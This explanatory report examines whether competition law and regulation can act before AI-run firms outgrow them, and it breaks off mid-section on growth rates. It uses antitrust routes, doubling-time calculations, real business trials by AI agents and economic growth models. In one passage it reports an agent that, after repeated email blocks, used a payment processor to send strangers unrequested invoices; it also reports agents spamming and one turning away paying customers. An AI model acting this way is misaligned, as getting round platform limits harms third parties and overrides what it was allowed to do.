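# Can Regulators Act Faster Than AI-Run Firms Grow?

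## What is being compared, and why it matters

Governments limit the power of private firms largely through competition law and economic regulation. An authority can block a merger or take a monopolist to court, and lawmakers can write rules for a whole industry. Each of these takes months or years, and the firm keeps growing in the meantime. Most firms grow only modestly in that time, so the delay does little harm. Some researchers expect AI-run businesses to grow much faster and much larger than those run by people. For AI-run businesses, the length of the delay could determine whether the law has any effect.

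An AI-run enterprise is a business in which AI agents make both the everyday and the strategic decisions. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Humans own the enterprise and at most approve an occasional decision. An AI company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, sells AI and has human managers. People easily confuse the two because AI companies grow fast and use their own products heavily. But an AI company's revenue is evidence of how much customers want AI, and only weak evidence of how well AI would manage a business.

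Corporate law already encourages owners to hand control to managers, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that owners could delegate even the big-picture monitoring of a company to machines. But Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires directors to be natural persons, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs*. An AI-run enterprise there would have humans on its board, and the important question would be whether they decided anything. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, uses a broader category, the "AI-enabled autonomous organization", which includes unincorporated entities with anonymous owners. Benedict sees early versions in systems such as Amazon's adaptive supply-chain software, though Amazon itself has human managers and so is not an AI-run enterprise.

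### The argument and the objection

Human firms tend to grow to a certain size and then stop. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, attributed this to coordination costs, which rise faster than the number of people involved. Employees have their own aims, so a firm must monitor, audit and bargain with them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can. Copies of one AGI, all serving the same person, would avoid most of these costs, so a company staffed with them could keep growing past the size where human firms stop. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI agents that take over human roles and gain power.

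In response to Wei Dai's post, Rohin Shah wrote that runaway growth would not happen with companies "because we already have institutions that prevent companies from gaining too ...". If he is right, the law limits how much money, how many customers and how much computing power an AI-run enterprise can gather, and open-ended accumulation is a smaller danger than we would expect from the economics alone.

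Arbel and colleagues give Shah's point a legal mechanism. They propose the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, and that can hold property and be sued in its own name. An AI agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so the threat of losing them should influence its behaviour. Courts could confiscate an A-corp's assets or dissolve it. Voters could bar AI from critical sectors, or adopt licences that tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness. None of this exists yet, and Arbel and colleagues warn that the opportunity to create it will not last indefinitely.

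US law forbids a merger when its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. Wei Dai replied to Shah that two existing monopolies in different industries might combine without doing either. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would cover the case, but wanted to ask a lawyer. Wei Dai also doubted that the institutions would last. Countries restrain giant firms partly because they are inefficient, and if AI removed the inefficiency, competition between countries would push them to allow such firms. Both agreed that domestic fear of concentrated power would still be a reason to restrain them.

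A second objection is that even a law with all the reach it needs may arrive too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how AI companies use their own systems internally, warned that such companies could make decisions faster than human regulators can monitor, investigate or respond. Benedict imagines an AI organization that starts buying shares in the morning, owns significant stakes in a dozen firms by noon and trades illegally on what it learns from them before the authorities intervene. A slower version is easier to believe, in which a firm doubles in size several times between the first complaint and the first order.

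A regulator's delay matters more when the firm keeps growing. The firm gains customers who depend on it and money to defend itself, and its market may tip, meaning that it settles on one firm and becomes hard to reopen to competition. Some enforcers have admitted that they acted too late in past cases.

### Older forms of the worry

The idea that control comes too late is much older than AI agents. David Collingridge set it out in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*, and scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). His example was the car, whose design and use a government could easily have altered in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air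 pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a legal restatement of the dilemma, explains that later control is hard because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it then obstruct control.

Collingridge wrote about technologies, and his dilemma applies only partly to firms. A small firm is easy to restrain, but a regulator has no good reason to pick it out from the thousands that will stay small. Years later the reason may be obvious, but by then employees, investors and customers all have something to lose. Restraining the firm is then harder, though seldom impossible. Unlike a technology, it has a name and a bank account, and a court can order it to sell a division.

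This advantage depends on three assumptions that, according to Benedict, underlie most regulation: officials can identify who is responsible, they can compel those people to comply, and enforcement happens within a defined jurisdiction. All three would hold for an incorporated AI-run enterprise with known owners, at least in its home country. They might all fail for an anonymous enterprise spread across borders, and a faster procedure would not help much in that case.

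Legal scholars also use the term "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, and credits earlier work by Marchant and colleagues (2011) and Moses (2007). The pacing problem differs from Collingridge's dilemma, although *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* treats the two as, in a sense, the same. The dilemma is mostly about knowledge, so even a legislature that could act overnight would face it. Because the pacing problem is about speed, it would remain even if everyone had understood the danger from the start. Better monitoring helps with the dilemma, but keeping pace requires quicker procedures or rules already in place.

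*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns robots and other physical AI systems, similarly separates an observational lag from an institutional one. It adds a distributive lag, which it would measure by how long distributional adjustment takes. For a fast-growing firm, the observational and institutional lags add up, because officials have to notice the growth before they can act on it.

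AI policy already shows this mismatch in speed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Even a rule that arrives on time can fail to cover the systems it was meant for. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers have since learned to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which a limit on training does not capture.

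### The three legal routes

The law can restrain a growing firm in three main ways. One is merger review, in which an authority examines a merger or takeover, usually before the parties complete it, and may block the deal or attach conditions. This restrains growth by acquisition, but it does not apply when a firm expands by hiring, building or copying its own software.

The second route is a case against a firm that already has market power. In the United States, the Sherman Act outlaws monopolization and attempts to monopolize. In the European Union, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits abusive conduct by dominant companies. The European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021) explains that such a case begins with a complaint or an investigation opened on the authority's own initiative. Officials must define the relevant market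 and establish that the firm dominates it before they can find abuse.

The third is rulemaking, in which a legislature passes a statute or an agency writes binding regulations under one. The resulting duties apply to every firm that meets the law's criteria. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), for example, places obligations on large online platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers".

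Lawyers call a monopoly case ex post enforcement because it targets a particular firm after a suspected violation. The DMA is an ex ante rule, which imposes duties in advance and requires no proof of harm. Merger review has features of both, since it usually happens before a deal closes but examines one deal at a time.

The choice between ex post and ex ante regulation is partly a choice about speed. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from a US law-and-economics think tank, traces the DMA to the premise that case-by-case antitrust often moves too slowly for digital markets. The DMA therefore doesn't require officials to define markets or prove dominance and anticompetitive effects. But it applies only to listed kinds of service, so a new provider of AI assistants can fall outside it however important the provider becomes, whereas the open-ended standards of competition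 law can still cover it. ICLE concludes that lawmakers should avoid early ex ante intervention in AI markets. *An Antimonopoly Approach* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that important parts of the AI industry are already stable enough to regulate and that ex ante tools will probably work better there than antitrust cases. The two papers disagree mainly about how settled the market is, and ICLE grants that competition law may be slow.

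An ex ante rule needs a trigger, a measurable condition such as turnover or number of users that starts a duty or a legal process. If officials have little or no discretion over what follows, the trigger is an automatic threshold. Ex post cases also allow faster action through an interim order, a temporary binding order issued before the final decision. The EU calls this an interim measure, and US courts call it a preliminary injunction or a temporary restraining order.

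### Growth by itself is generally lawful

All of these tools are limited because a firm may generally grow as large as it likes by selling more. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) states that obtaining a monopoly through superior products, innovation or business acumen is legal. Courts first ask whether the firm has monopoly power, which they typically do not find if it makes less than half of the sales in a market. Then they ask whether it gained or kept that power by improper means, such as predatory pricing or exclusive contracts that shut out rivals.

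In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court goes further and calls the mere possession of monopoly power "an important element of the free-market system". The court reasoned that the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a short period, draws able people into taking risks. European law also allows a firm to hold a dominant position but not to abuse it, as the law firm Soulier Avocats explains in its note *Abuse of a dominant market position*.

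An AI-run enterprise that wins customers by charging less and working through the night breaks no antitrust law, so those laws may never restrain it, however efficient the courts become. Its overall size also matters little, because courts measure power market by market. An enterprise with a fifth of the sales in each of thirty markets could be among the largest businesses in a country without having monopoly power in any of those markets.

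Lawmakers can write a rule that applies to firms because of their size, before anyone has shown that they caused harm. They then face error costs, meaning the harm of restraining a firm that should have been left alone or of leaving alone a firm that needed restraint. The Supreme Court warned about the first error, but fast growth makes the second more harmful.

### Measuring delay against growth

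We can compare the law with a growing firm by measuring both in time. The enforcement lag is the time from the conduct or growth that causes concern to the first binding constraint on the firm. Announcing an investigation does not end the lag, because the announcement does not bind the firm.

On the firm's side the measure is doubling time: how long a quantity such as revenue takes to double at its current growth rate. If the quantity grows by a fraction *g* in each period, then after *n* periods it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *n* gives

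doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the answer comes out in the same periods as *g*. Take an invented firm whose annual revenue rises from $2 million to $6 million in one year. It has grown by 200%, so *g* is 2, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or about 0.63 years, which is seven and a half months. Many people know a shortcut, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works well for a savings account, but here it would give about four months, so it is no use for firms that grow this fast.

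Dividing the enforcement lag by the doubling time gives the number of doublings during the lag, and 2 raised to that number is the growth factor. This assumes a constant growth rate, which rarely lasts long. Each quantity also needs its own calculation, since a firm's revenue, customers and computing power may double at different speeds.

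## How fast AI-run firms and AI companies grow today

Most AI-run enterprises today are small experiments with a few hundred or a thousand dollars of capital, while the largest AI companies take in billions of dollars every quarter. The experiments are direct evidence of how well AI agents manage a business, but nearly all are too short to measure a growth rate. AI companies have better revenue data, though people run them.

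### New businesses that AI agents started

In *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), a test by the research group Andon Labs, AI models start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Andon Labs published results in December 2026 for three of the most capable models available: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each model founded five businesses, with $1,000 of capital each, and had 77 hours to think of products, build websites, advertise and find paying customers.

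Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a payment processor, web hosting, a browser and email, and that the model could start further agents. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages to strangers. The businesses had to deliver their product within 24 hours, make refunds easy, and sell something customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

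All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra won without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and applied the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay. Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

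Claude's results are more useful for judging growth because Claude made sales. Most of its revenue came from funeral programmes ($338) and energy-code reports for builders who needed permits ($316). The funeral business still lost $503, the worst result of the 15. Claude's five businesses together lost $1,013 on revenue of $698, so they must have spent about $1,711 and earned back about 41 cents per dollar.

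Advertising explains much of the shortfall. All 12 sales in the test came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of people who clicked on Claude's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $1,640, close to what Claude spent, though filling the extra orders would have added costs. Andon Labs concluded that the best models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close, which is plausible given these figures.

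The test is limited because it covered only five businesses per model, ran for three days in the Christmas shopping season, and ranked models by profit, which favors models that attempt little. Few human founders would make a profit in their first 77 hours either. The losses also exclude the models' computing costs, which Faisal notes Andon Labs did not publish.

An earlier trial with looser rules gives an idea of that cost. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), Bottleneck Labs, a company that experiments with autonomous businesses, gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as they could. In 72 hours the agents spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on running the models, or $400 per business for the latter. A similar computing cost in MMM-Bench would have roughly tripled the average loss, from $183 to $583. The two trials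 used different models and tools, so this is only a rough guide.

The seven agents earned nothing except $5 that one of them paid itself. They attracted 11 genuine visitors and sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check the quality of other people's software. When it reached the sending limit on its email account, it bought a subscription to another service, which temporarily blocked it after 113 messages. It then turned to its payment processor, which would email invoices for it, and sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled every invoice. Most of the agents chose to spend most of their time asleep, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

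### Existing businesses that AI agents took over

A new business has to find its first customer, which takes time whoever runs it. An agent that takes over a working business skips this step. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a July 2026 test in which the same company, Bottleneck Labs, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a small iPhone app with 61 users, along with $350 and 24 hours to grow the business as much as possible.

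The business ended the day with 66 users, no new revenue and a loss of $447. Only $99.50 of the loss came out of its accounts, so the rest was presumably the cost of running the model. The agent made several useful changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise, but websites that screen out automated visitors kept blocking it. Near the deadline, it paid a testing service for 50 testers and encouraged them to buy the app. It also changed the price six times in 12 hours and finally made the app free.

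Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, has run a longer trial. It bought three small online businesses and put them under Steve, a network of AI agents that plans the work, carries it out and rewrites its own instructions when a forecast turns out wrong. Stanciuc (2026) reported the results in November in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Monthly revenue had risen 127.7% at one business. At another it was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought the business, though Skyfall says a five-year decline has ended. Steve had run the third for only a week.

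The first business made its gain over a quarter, so the formula from the previous section gives

ln 2 ÷ ln 2.277 = 0.84 quarters, or about 2.5 months.

This is the only doubling time from these trials that starts from revenue above zero, and it is very short. It comes from one business out of three, and Skyfall had been running that business on Steve for "over two months", so some of the quarter's growth may have come before the agents took over. In July, Skyfall announced that it aimed to double a business's revenue within six months, and one of its businesses has now done so in half that time.

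Skyfall's businesses only partly fit the definition of an AI-run enterprise, because a human owner sets the direction and makes the most important decisions. The agents do the rest within spending limits and other rules the owner has written. Other firms use the word "autonomous" still more loosely. Indie Hackers' *Building an autonomous business and closing in on $1M ARR* profiles Swan AI, which reached nearly $1 million in annual recurring revenue after about a year. Swan AI has no staff besides its three cofounders, but they still manage the firm.

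### A simulated business

Real trials cost money and differ in their rules, so it's hard to use them to tell whether AI agents are improving. A simulation gives every model the same problem. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates prices by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the average year-end bank balance over five runs.

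GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the record scores and found that the record rises by about $822 per real-world month. The best models keep working at a steady rate through the whole year and get good prices from suppliers, either by bargaining or by looking for other suppliers.

People could probably still do much better. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. GPT-6 Astra reaches a quarter of that. At $822 a month, models would need nearly five more years to close the gap, but they may do it sooner, since GPT-6 Astra's lead over second place alone equals five months of growth at that rate. The $63,000 is an estimate rather than a score that a person obtained. Skyfall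 did test people in late 2025 on its own simulator, an amusement park game, and Stanciuc reports that they ran the park several times better than the leading AI agents of that time.

The $822 measures how quickly new models get better at managing, not how quickly a firm grows under one model. Models could keep getting better at managing for years before the firms they run grow any faster.

### Why percentages from a tiny base mislead

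Skyfall's best business doubled in about 2.5 months, and a large AI company has recently grown at much the same rate. Growing that fast is harder for the large company. A business that earns $1,000 a month can double by finding a few more customers, but one that earns $17 billion a quarter needs its customers to spend another $17 billion a quarter, and it needs the computers to serve them.

Growth rates calculated from a small base can be very misleading. The iPhone app went from 61 to 66 users in a day, a rise of 8.2% and a doubling time of 8.8 days. At that rate, it would have had more users than there are people on Earth in about eight months. But the rate is based on only five new users, some of whom may have been testers the agent paid for.

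Vending-Bench 2 has a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra turns $500 into $15,515, so its money doubles every 2.4 months on average. But the business has one machine on one street, and even the strong human strategy reaches only about $63,000. Early growth mostly reflects how little the business started with. Doubling zero gives zero, so a business that starts with no revenue, as the MMM-Bench businesses did, has no doubling time.

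Chance also affects growth more at this size. One large order can double a small firm's monthly revenue. Among many small firms, a few will double in any quarter whether or not they are well managed, and those are the firms people write about.

A regulator also cares about how much a firm controls, and a tiny firm must grow a lot before it controls anything important. Growing from $1,000 to $1 billion in monthly revenue takes about 20 doublings, which is more than four years at 2.5 months each, even if growth never slows. The doubling time of a firm that is already large therefore matters much more for enforcement than that of a tiny one.

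### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's fast growth is the best documented of any large AI company's, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that its revenue was $17 billion from July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier.

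Over the year, revenue multiplied by 17 ÷ 1.4, or about 12.1. The doubling time was

ln 2 ÷ ln 12.1 = 0.28 years, or about 3.3 months.

That average hides a change in the middle of 2026. Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and by about 47% in the third. With *g* at 1.44 and then at 0.47, the formula gives

second quarter: ln 2 ÷ ln 2.44 = 0.78 quarters, or about 2.3 months;

third quarter: ln 2 ÷ ln 1.47 = 1.80 quarters, or about 5.4 months.

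The doubling time of Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled in three months. Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, so the slowdown wasn't just the result of the same dollar increase being a smaller share of a bigger total. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, which leaves about $4.6 billion for the first quarter after subtracting the second and third. Quarterly revenue therefore grew by about $7 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

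Lower prices explain a little of this. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue. Without them, growth would have been about 52% and the doubling time about five months. Computing power may have been a tighter limit. Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on renting computing capacity at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. It has now committed to spend $895.4 billion, about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. ABC News reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months.

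We can follow Anthropic's growth further back through its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts it at $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion that December, $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May, a figure Fortune (2026) also gives. On average, the run rate doubled every 3.1 months during 2024, every 3.8 months during 2025 and every 2.1 months in the first five months of 2026. This growth lasted more than two years and multiplied the run rate several hundredfold, so a small starting base cannot explain it.

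### Other fast growers at a similar size

OpenAI has grown more slowly than Anthropic but still very fast. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. Epoch AI put the growth rate at 3.2 times a year, which means revenue doubled about every 7.2 months.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looked for companies whose annual revenue grew from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years. It found Google (2002–2005), Uber (2014–2017), the gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015–2018) and the vaccine maker Moderna, whose sales jumped in 2021 because of the pandemic. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, so a company that grows this much in three years doubles its revenue at least every 11 months on average.

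| Company | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 2024 to December 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 3.8 months |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 to August 2025 | $2 billion to $13 billion | 7.2 months |
| Uber, 2014 to 2017 | under $1 billion to over $10 billion | 11 months or less |
| Google, in the year it first reached $10 billion | 2 times a year | 12 months |

The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are run rates, which pass a milestone sooner than the yearly revenue figures used for Google and Uber. OpenAI's annualised revenue was already $13 billion in August 2025, but Peers, in *OpenAI, Forecasts and Guesses*, gives $13 billion as its revenue for all of 2025. The difference affects when a company reaches $10 billion much more than it affects the doubling time, so Anthropic's lead over Google and Uber is real.

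Skild AI, which sells software that controls robots, is a smaller example. Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, reported that it reached a run rate of $100 million ten months after launch. Its run rate doubled every month and a half if it was $1 million at launch, or every three months if it was already $10 million. Anthropic's run rate was about $100 million in January 2024, and it grew more than tenfold in the next 11 months.

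Few companies keep growing like this once they are large. Of the four companies on Epoch AI's list, only Google later reached $100 billion in yearly revenue. The Decoder, summarising Epoch AI's work, reports that seven US companies in the past fifty years have gone from $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest at seven years each, so their revenue doubled about every two years, while Google took ten years. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, less than a year after its run rate passed $10 billion.

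Anthropic and OpenAI are famous because they grew so fast, whereas nobody picked the MMM-Bench businesses for their success. A fair comparison would include the many human startups that never found a customer. But people manage Moderna and every company in the table, so the fastest recorded growth at any large size belongs to human-run firms. A firm that doubles every few months is already a problem for regulators, even though AI agents have not yet run a large business.

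## How fast fully automated firms could grow, and what would slow them

New employees often need months to become useful, and the best people are hard to find. An AI-run firm could copy its best AI worker onto as many computers as it could afford. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google with a million AI software engineers, each with the skill and judgement of its best human engineers. In this scenario, Google could also copy whole teams and replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive, all following the same plan. The essay's author gave it only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

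The essay takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. An AI-run company would consist mostly of software, so its owners could start a second one in another industry with everything the first had learned.

The copies still need computers to run on, so how fast the enterprise grows depends on how much it earns from the computers it has and how much of those earnings it spends on more computers.

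### Growth from reinvested profits

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed economic models in which machines can do all the work of making more machines. In a simple version, capital (the stock of machines) grows at a rate equal to the share of output reinvested times the output per unit of capital, minus the fraction that wears out. We can adapt this to a firm by subtracting running costs and the replacement of worn-out equipment first. What remains, as a fraction of the firm's capital, is its return on capital, and

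growth rate = return on capital × share reinvested.

Take an invented enterprise with $10 million of computers and other equipment. After all its costs it makes $800,000 a month, a return of 8%. Its owners take a quarter of the profit, and it spends the other $600,000 on more equipment. Its capital then grows by 0.08 × 0.75 = 6% a month, so the doubling time is

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.06 = 11.9 months.

After three years the AI-run firm would have about $81 million of capital. A human-run firm can reinvest its profits too, but new machines earn little until it finds people to work with them. The AI-run firm's new computers are also its new workers, so the model treats each extra dollar as earning as much as the last, which is its most doubtful assumption.

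A return of 8% a month is far above what most businesses earn. The argument that AI could achieve it depends on how cheap machine labour might be. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The calculation assumes that the robot's work still sells at the human price, and it leaves out the factory, materials and customers the robot needs, so a firm full of such robots would take much longer than six weeks to double.

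### Models of a fully automated economy

Economists and AI researchers have mostly modelled whole economies rather than single firms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, defined explosive growth as a year in which world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak. They gave three reasons to expect it if AI can broadly replace human workers: more workers produce more ideas as well as more goods, the number of AI workers could rise very quickly, and automating many tasks within a few years would cause a large one-off jump in output.

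For the second reason, they derived a condition. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost no more than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimated the cost at $15,000, so an economy would have to save at least 20% of its output, which Western countries have historically done. The result depends heavily on that estimate. If an AI worker cost $150,000, the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

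Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model of the feedback between AI and the economy. Investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In the model, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that growth could pass 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, but that 30% growth requires AI to do 50–70% of them. When AI could do 40% of tasks, growth still reached 12% in a version where displaced workers cannot change jobs, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research.

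GATE's default settings produce 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, called some of the cost assumptions controversial but welcomed the model as a starting point for argument. In the model, a single imaginary planner makes every investment decision. The technical paper *GATE* acknowledges that this leaves out competition and market power, so the model cannot show how fast one firm would outgrow another.

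Binder started from physical production instead, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated that if AI and robots did all the work, using 2017 production methods and no new technology, the economy could double its output about once a year. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the US economy produces, partly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. If the economy could build its own workers, investing much more would make sense. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a more technical account of this calculation, lists several other estimates that roughly agree, including one by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of the research group Forethought.

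*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* estimates how much faster growth could be if firms redesigned production around cheap AI labour. They could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to some older methods. For example, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers used less machinery per ton of steel than a 2017 mill with five, an advantage when workers cost almost nothing. The author calls the list of changes a "grab bag", and several of the estimates are very uncertain.

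Korinek and Suh (2024), quoted in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), found slower growth of 18% a year if AI takes 20 years to automate all work. These growth rates correspond to the following doubling times.

| Model | Main assumption | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | Full automation within 20 years | 4.2 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | $15,000 per AI worker, at least 20% of output saved | 2.6 years or less |
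| Epoch AI | AI gradually learns to do every task | 12 years, falling to 18 months |
| Binder | Full automation, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder | Full automation, all output reinvested | about 12 months |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* | As above, with production redesigned | 4 to 8 months |

### What would slow a firm down

An AI-run enterprise needs chips and electricity for every new worker. Electricity supply is slow to expand because power plants require so much capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* models the change from today's economy to an automated one, and in its model energy output takes about four years to double and then about two years to double again. There is more dispute about how quickly chip production could grow. The series predicts no serious shortage, because chips are a small part of the capital that an automated economy needs. A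 commenter on Part 1 replied that such a complex industry may not be able to expand quickly, however much is spent on it. A single firm doesn't have to wait for total supply to grow, since it can outbid other users, but this is expensive, as Anthropic found when it rented capacity at short notice.

Outside capital can make a firm grow faster than its profits allow. To double in four months, the invented enterprise would have to grow by 18.9% a month. Even if it reinvested its whole 8% monthly return, investors would have to supply the other 10.9%. That is about $1.1 million in the first month, but about $1.1 billion a month once the enterprise has $10 billion of capital. Investors may not be willing to supply this much, even to a good business. The best plan in GATE was to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, 50 times the $500 billion that Potlogea and Ho give for OpenAI's Stargate project,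 and they could not fully explain the difference.

Customers also have limited money. Potlogea and Ho estimate that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year in total. An enterprise that began with revenue of $50 billion and doubled every four months would pass that figure in 40 months. It would have to cut its prices or find new kinds of customer long before then. Physical goods leave more room for growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. A commenter on Part 1 asked who would buy everything if the economy doubled every month. Others answered that automated factories could supply one another, or that governments in an arms race could buy weapons without limit, but neither would help an enterprise that sells to households.

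A firm that makes physical things has to wait for factories. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) found that building one takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. Parts could also limit growth. The current supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year worldwide, though that is some 30 times the number built in 2025 and suppliers could add capacity. During the Second World War, with almost unlimited money and government backing, US output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and synthetic rubber 4.65-fold, doubling about every eight months and every five and a half months respectively.

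Construction delays cost more when a firm is growing fast. Part 3 illustrates this with a simple model in which each dollar of working capital earns *a* dollars a year, the firm reinvests everything, and new equipment takes *L* years to start working. If capital grows at a steady continuous rate *k*, the firm paid for the equipment that starts work today when it was smaller by a factor of e^(−*kL*). Therefore

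*k* = *a* × e^(−*kL*),

and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ *k*. With *a* = 2 and no delay, capital doubles every 4.2 months. A six-month delay raises this to 7.3 months. Even if the firm then became twice as profitable, it would still need 4.9 months. A software business that rents computers avoids most of the delay, as long as someone else has already built the data centres.

Unreliable agents lower the return directly. In the recent trial of newly founded businesses, Claude earned back about 41 cents per dollar spent, and reinvesting in a business like that increases the losses. Occasional mistakes can greatly slow even a profitable enterprise's growth. If the invented enterprise lost a fifth of its capital to one bad decision each year, its doubling time would rise from 12 months to more than 17. Copying may make this worse, because all the copies have the same faults and could make the same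 mistake at once.

Rivals can usually buy the same AI. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji (OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared), Rock and Talamàs, argues that when anyone can get expert-level intelligence cheaply, firms will struggle to keep the profits from their ideas. The few companies that control the best AI could charge more for it, while customers use their own AI to find lower prices. If competition cut the invented enterprise's return from 8% to 4% a month, its doubling time would rise to about 23 months. *What fully automated firms will look like* suggests that private data and know-how would still protect a firm. Chatterji and colleagues are less sure, since a rival's AI might work out the firm's secrets.

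### Growing faster than the economy

A firm that grows faster than the economy makes up a rising share of it, and that share cannot pass 100%. If the firm doubles every *F* months and the economy every *M* months, the firm's share doubles every

1 ÷ (1/*F* − 1/*M*) months.

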